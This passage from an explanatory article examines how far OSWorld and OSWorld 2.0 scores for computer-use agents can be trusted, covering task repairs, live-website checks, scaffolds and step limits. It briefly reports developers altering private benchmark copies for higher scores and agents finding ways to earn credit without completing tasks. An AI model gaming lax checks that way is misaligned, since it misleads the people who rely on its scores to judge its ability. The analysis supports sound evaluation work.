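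The audit also could not detect undeserved passes, because Dong and colleagues selected only attempts the benchmark had recorded as failures. An agent that shrank the spreadsheet to 10% would have passed, so its attempt would not have entered the sample. Without a similar audit of passes, it is unclear whether grading errors raise or lower an agent's score overall.

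## Can OSWorld scores track progress over time?

XLANG Lab has repaired many of OSWorld's faulty tasks and evaluation functions, which makes new scores more accurate but harder to compare with old ones. According to Epoch AI, the July 2025 revision, OSWorld-Verified, changed most of the instructions and evaluation functions. By the time Epoch published its review three months later, XLANG Lab had edited about 10% of the instructions again. If an edit fixes a task that was impossible or needlessly hard, scores rise even when agents have not improved.

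Designers usually don't change a benchmark's tasks after release unless they said from the start that they would keep replacing them. Epoch praises the effort to correct OSWorld's errors but calls the continual editing highly atypical. Many people also still write just "OSWorld" when they mean the revised version, which adds to the confusion.

Suppose that errors make 36 of the 361 tasks impossible and that an agent completes 217 of the others, for a score of 60.1%. If XLANG Lab repairs all 36 and the agent passes every one, it completes 253 tasks and scores 70.1%, a rise of ten points with no change in ability.

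That is the extreme case. The agent had passed about two thirds of the working tasks, and if it passed the repaired ones at the same rate, it would gain 24 tasks, or 6.7 points. Repairs can also lower scores, for example when a proper check replaces a lax one.

One rough comparison suggests that the July revision did not raise every agent's score. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent scored 32.6% in January 2025 with a limit of 50 steps, according to Steel.dev, a website that collects benchmark results. In July, XLANG Lab tested a related model that OpenAI offered to developers, using the revised tasks and the same step limit. It scored 31.3%. The two models may differ, so the revision could still have changed scores by a few points.

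### Tasks that depend on live websites

About 10% of the tasks use live data from the internet, so they can change even if XLANG Lab doesn't edit them. In Epoch's example, the agent has to find the cheapest hotel in New York City for two adults next weekend. The agent searches TripAdvisor, and the evaluation function then checks for particular items on the page the agent reaches.

The function finds these items by their absolute XPaths, which are addresses based on position. A web page is made of nested blocks, and an address such as `/html/body/div[2]/div[1]/span` points to text in the first block inside the second block of the page. If TripAdvisor adds a banner at the top, the second block becomes the third, the address points to the wrong place, and an agent that found the right hotel fails the task.

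XLANG Lab ran into many problems of this kind. Speedtest.net removed an export button that one task relied on, and the car rental site Budget.com began showing CAPTCHAs, puzzles that keep out automated visitors. NBA.com blocked visitors from some regions, so an agent's score could depend on where the tester's machine was.

In the July revision, XLANG Lab replaced some checks of a page's structure with checks of its web address, which changes less often. It also swapped the ticket site SeatGeek for Ticketek and labelled the tasks most likely to change. The weakness remained, since the TripAdvisor check was still in the version Epoch reviewed that autumn.

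Changes to websites usually make OSWorld tasks harder, so the same agent's score can drift down for months. It can then jump after a benchmark update, because repairs to the tasks usually make them easier.

### Why XLANG Lab changed the tasks

XLANG Lab says it revised OSWorld because the original scores were already becoming unreliable. The lab had spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before the 2024 release, but users later reported about 300 faults. (Its announcement gives both "300+" and "nearly 300".) About ten people worked for roughly two months to fix the faults.

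Some faults were in the set-up of the virtual machine. One task asked the agent to insert a screenshot at the cursor in a document, and the set-up script pressed the down key eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line. If LibreOffice Writer was still loading, the key presses had no effect and the task began in the wrong state. In other cases, an agent found a solution that the designers had missed. For example, they had marked changing VS Code's background as impossible, but an agent could do it by installing an extension.

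XLANG Lab also found that developers had little reason to report such faults. Many kept their own copies of the benchmark, and some altered tasks to get higher scores. This answers part of Epoch's objection well, because leaving the official tasks alone would not have kept the scores comparable. Developers would have gone on changing their own copies in private.

The two organisations disagree about what changed in July. Epoch says that the update changed most instructions and most evaluation functions. XLANG Lab says that it mainly changed the evaluation functions, to keep scores continuous, and rewrote instructions only when "absolutely necessary". The number of reported faults is not enough to determine which account is right, because one task can have several faults.

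A new instruction can change the work an agent has to do, whereas a corrected evaluation function marks the same work more fairly. But a change to the marking can also make new scores hard to compare with old ones. XLANG Lab replaced pass-or-fail marking with scores between 0 and 1 for some document comparisons, so an agent can now earn credit for work that used to count as a failure.

To make results comparable again, XLANG Lab tested a range of agents on the revised tasks and offered to run new agents itself. A developer who wants a verified score must let the lab run and publish the agent's code, though trusted institutions may submit records of their own runs instead. The official *OSWorld* page lists verified results separately from self-reported ones. Central testing removes many differences between testers, but two verified scores from different months may still come from different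 versions of a task.

### Headline scores since July 2025

All scores in this table are for OSWorld-Verified. The verified results come from XLANG Lab's announcement and Yutori's copy of the official rankings, and the others come from the companies that made the models.

| Date | Agent | Score | Scaffold | Run or verified by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.76% | Agent framework with code, 150 steps | XLANG Lab |
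| October 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 69.9% | Agent framework with code, best of 10 attempts | XLANG Lab |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% | Anthropic's own, 100 steps, average of 5 runs | Anthropic |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | Agent framework with code, 100 steps | XLANG Lab |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | No coding channel, 100 steps | XLANG Lab |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 86.1% | Alibaba's own | Alibaba |
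| September 2026 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 82.0% | Xiaomi's own | Xiaomi |

When Epoch wrote that the best models had reached almost 70%, the top verified result was Agent S3's 69.9%. A week before the review appeared, TheAGI Company had announced 76.26% for its own agent, based on its own tests, so the top score already depended on whether self-reported results were counted.

Much of the rise since then must be real. In July 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.6% in the official rankings with a limit of 100 steps and no coding channel. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% under the same conditions in August 2026, a gain of 50 points. By October 2025, XLANG Lab had again edited the instructions for about 10% of the tasks, and about 10% of the tasks use live websites. Even if all these tasks had gone from impossible to solved, they would account for only about 20 of the 50 points. Later edits may also have raised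 scores, but they would have to be very extensive to explain the rest.

Small differences are less reliable. Claude Fable 5 beat Claude Opus 5 by 2.6 points, or about nine tasks, in August 2026, but each model had only one run. Across ten runs of Agent S3 with GPT-5, scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the two Claude models vary as much from run to run, chance alone could easily produce a 2.6-point gap.

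### How the scaffold changes the score

Even when the tasks stay the same, a model's score can vary widely depending on its scaffold, the number of steps it may take and the number of attempts it gets.

| Model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 23.0% on its own | 56.0% inside Agent S2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% with 15 steps | 62.9% with 100 steps |
| GPT-5 in Agent S3 | 62.6% with one attempt | 69.9% with the best of 10 |
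| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% in the official rankings | 78.5% in Anthropic's revised scaffold |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 79.6% in Anthropic's old scaffold | 85.4% in the revised one |

Agents had only 15 steps in 2024, and testers now allow more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 20 points when its limit rose from 15 steps to 100, so part of the climb from 12.24% in 2024 comes from the extra steps.

A scaffold can distort the comparison between two generations of a model, as the case of Claude Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two changes to the scaffold. Anthropic fixed a bug in the model's tool for zooming in on part of the screen, which had caused trouble when the model sent several actions at once. It also raised the model's output limit per turn from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, which leaves more room for reasoning before each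 action.

Anthropic then retested the old model in a revised scaffold and concluded that it had been underreporting the model's performance. The score rose by 5.8 points, or about 21 tasks, from 79.6% to 85.4%. The model's successor, Claude Mythos 5, scored 85.0% in the revised scaffold, so the two are practically level. Comparing that score with the old model's original 79.6% makes the new model seem to have improved by more than five points.

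### What a score near 90% means

Epoch estimates that about 10% of the tasks are invalid, which might suggest that even a perfect agent could score no more than 90%. If 36 of the 361 tasks are invalid, 325 remain, or 90.0%. The Intelligence-Indeed Agent scored 90.2%, less than one task above that level.

But 90% is a limit only if agents fail every invalid task, and some of those tasks have lax checks that accept poor work. XLANG Lab may also have repaired some invalid tasks since Epoch counted them, and the 10% figure is a rounded estimate.

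Suppose that a share *b* of the tasks is invalid, and that an agent passes a share *v* of the valid tasks and a share *w* of the invalid ones. Its score is then:

(1 − *b*)*v* + *bw*

With *b* at 10% and a score of 90.2%, the agent could have completed almost all of the valid tasks or failed about one in nine of them, depending on how many invalid tasks it passed. It completed 94.7% of the valid tasks if it passed half of the invalid ones, and 89.1% if it passed them all.

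Scores this high are well above the students' 72%, but that figure comes from the original tasks. XLANG Lab also compared results across versions in July 2025, when it put CoACT-1 at 84.4% of human performance. That percentage would be lower if people did better on the revised tasks than on the originals.

Mengqi Yuan called the original benchmark "nearly saturated" in a September 2026 talk. Yuan worked on the 2025 revision and led the work on its successor. Snorkel AI, a data company that supported the successor, published the talk.

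### How OSWorld 2.0 responds

XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the original tasks (*OSWORLD 2.0*, 2026). In one of them, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It follows a PDF guide, picks the right amount from a cluttered receipt, traces the payment through email and a bank account, and finds an employee number in an earlier claim. While it works, a new email changes what it has to do.

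Several features address problems that Epoch found in the original. XLANG Lab built 31 websites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat, so that agents don't have to use live ones. It controls what the sites contain, so they don't change their layout or block agents without warning. A language model also plays the user and is given a limited set of facts about the task, so an agent that meets a gap or a contradiction can ask about it.

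XLANG Lab also checked the grading more thoroughly. Two people completed each task independently, and then several leading agents attempted it. These attempts exposed valid solutions that the designers had missed and ways to earn credit without completing the task. For example, if the task is to find the shortest walking route, a script that checks only the places along the way would also accept a driving route.

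Each task has an average of about 27 checkpoints. Once the agent has finished, evaluation functions inspect these checkpoints and produce two scores. Binary accuracy is the share of tasks in which the agent satisfies every checkpoint, while the partial-credit score also gives credit for unfinished work. An agent that satisfies 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints gets 96% partial credit on that task but nothing towards its binary accuracy. The best agent in the 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.8, had a binary accuracy of 20.6% and a partial-credit score of 54.8%, so mixing the two measures would create a large and false impression of progress.

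Binary accuracy has risen quickly. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported 41.7%, or about 45 of the 108 tasks. The underlying model's true score is probably a little higher, because Anthropic counted a task as failed whenever the model's safeguards intervened. In early December, Claude Opus 5 led Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard with 44.33%.

These figures cannot be read as a single trend, because XLANG Lab has already revised the new benchmark. Steel.dev notes that the June and August 2026 releases differ in both tasks and grading. Anthropic used the August release with further repairs, some of which it had proposed itself, and warned that its results are not directly comparable with earlier releases. The doubling since June therefore reflects both better models and changes to the benchmark.

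Anthropic addressed this by retesting its older models under the same conditions. Claude Fable 5 scored 36.1% and Claude Opus 5 scored 39.6%, which puts Claude Fable 5.1 ahead by about six tasks and two tasks respectively. These comparisons are much more reliable than one with the 20.6% from June. Snorkel AI's leaderboard shows why the conditions matter, since it also lists a second result for Claude Opus 5 of only 31.43% at the same effort level.

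Results for some other leading models cannot be compared on this scale. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Steel.dev lists only partial-credit scores from a subset of tasks that runs offline. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) noted in early September that XLANG Lab had not updated the official rankings since June 25, so readers had to collect newer results from companies that had tested under different conditions.

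Epoch AI now reports OSWorld 2.0 as a separate benchmark rather than adding its scores to the old series. Its chart shows binary accuracy from the public leaderboard, with a limit of 500 steps per task. Partial-credit scores appear only in the downloadable data, along with each agent's reasoning setting, tools, step limit and estimated cost.
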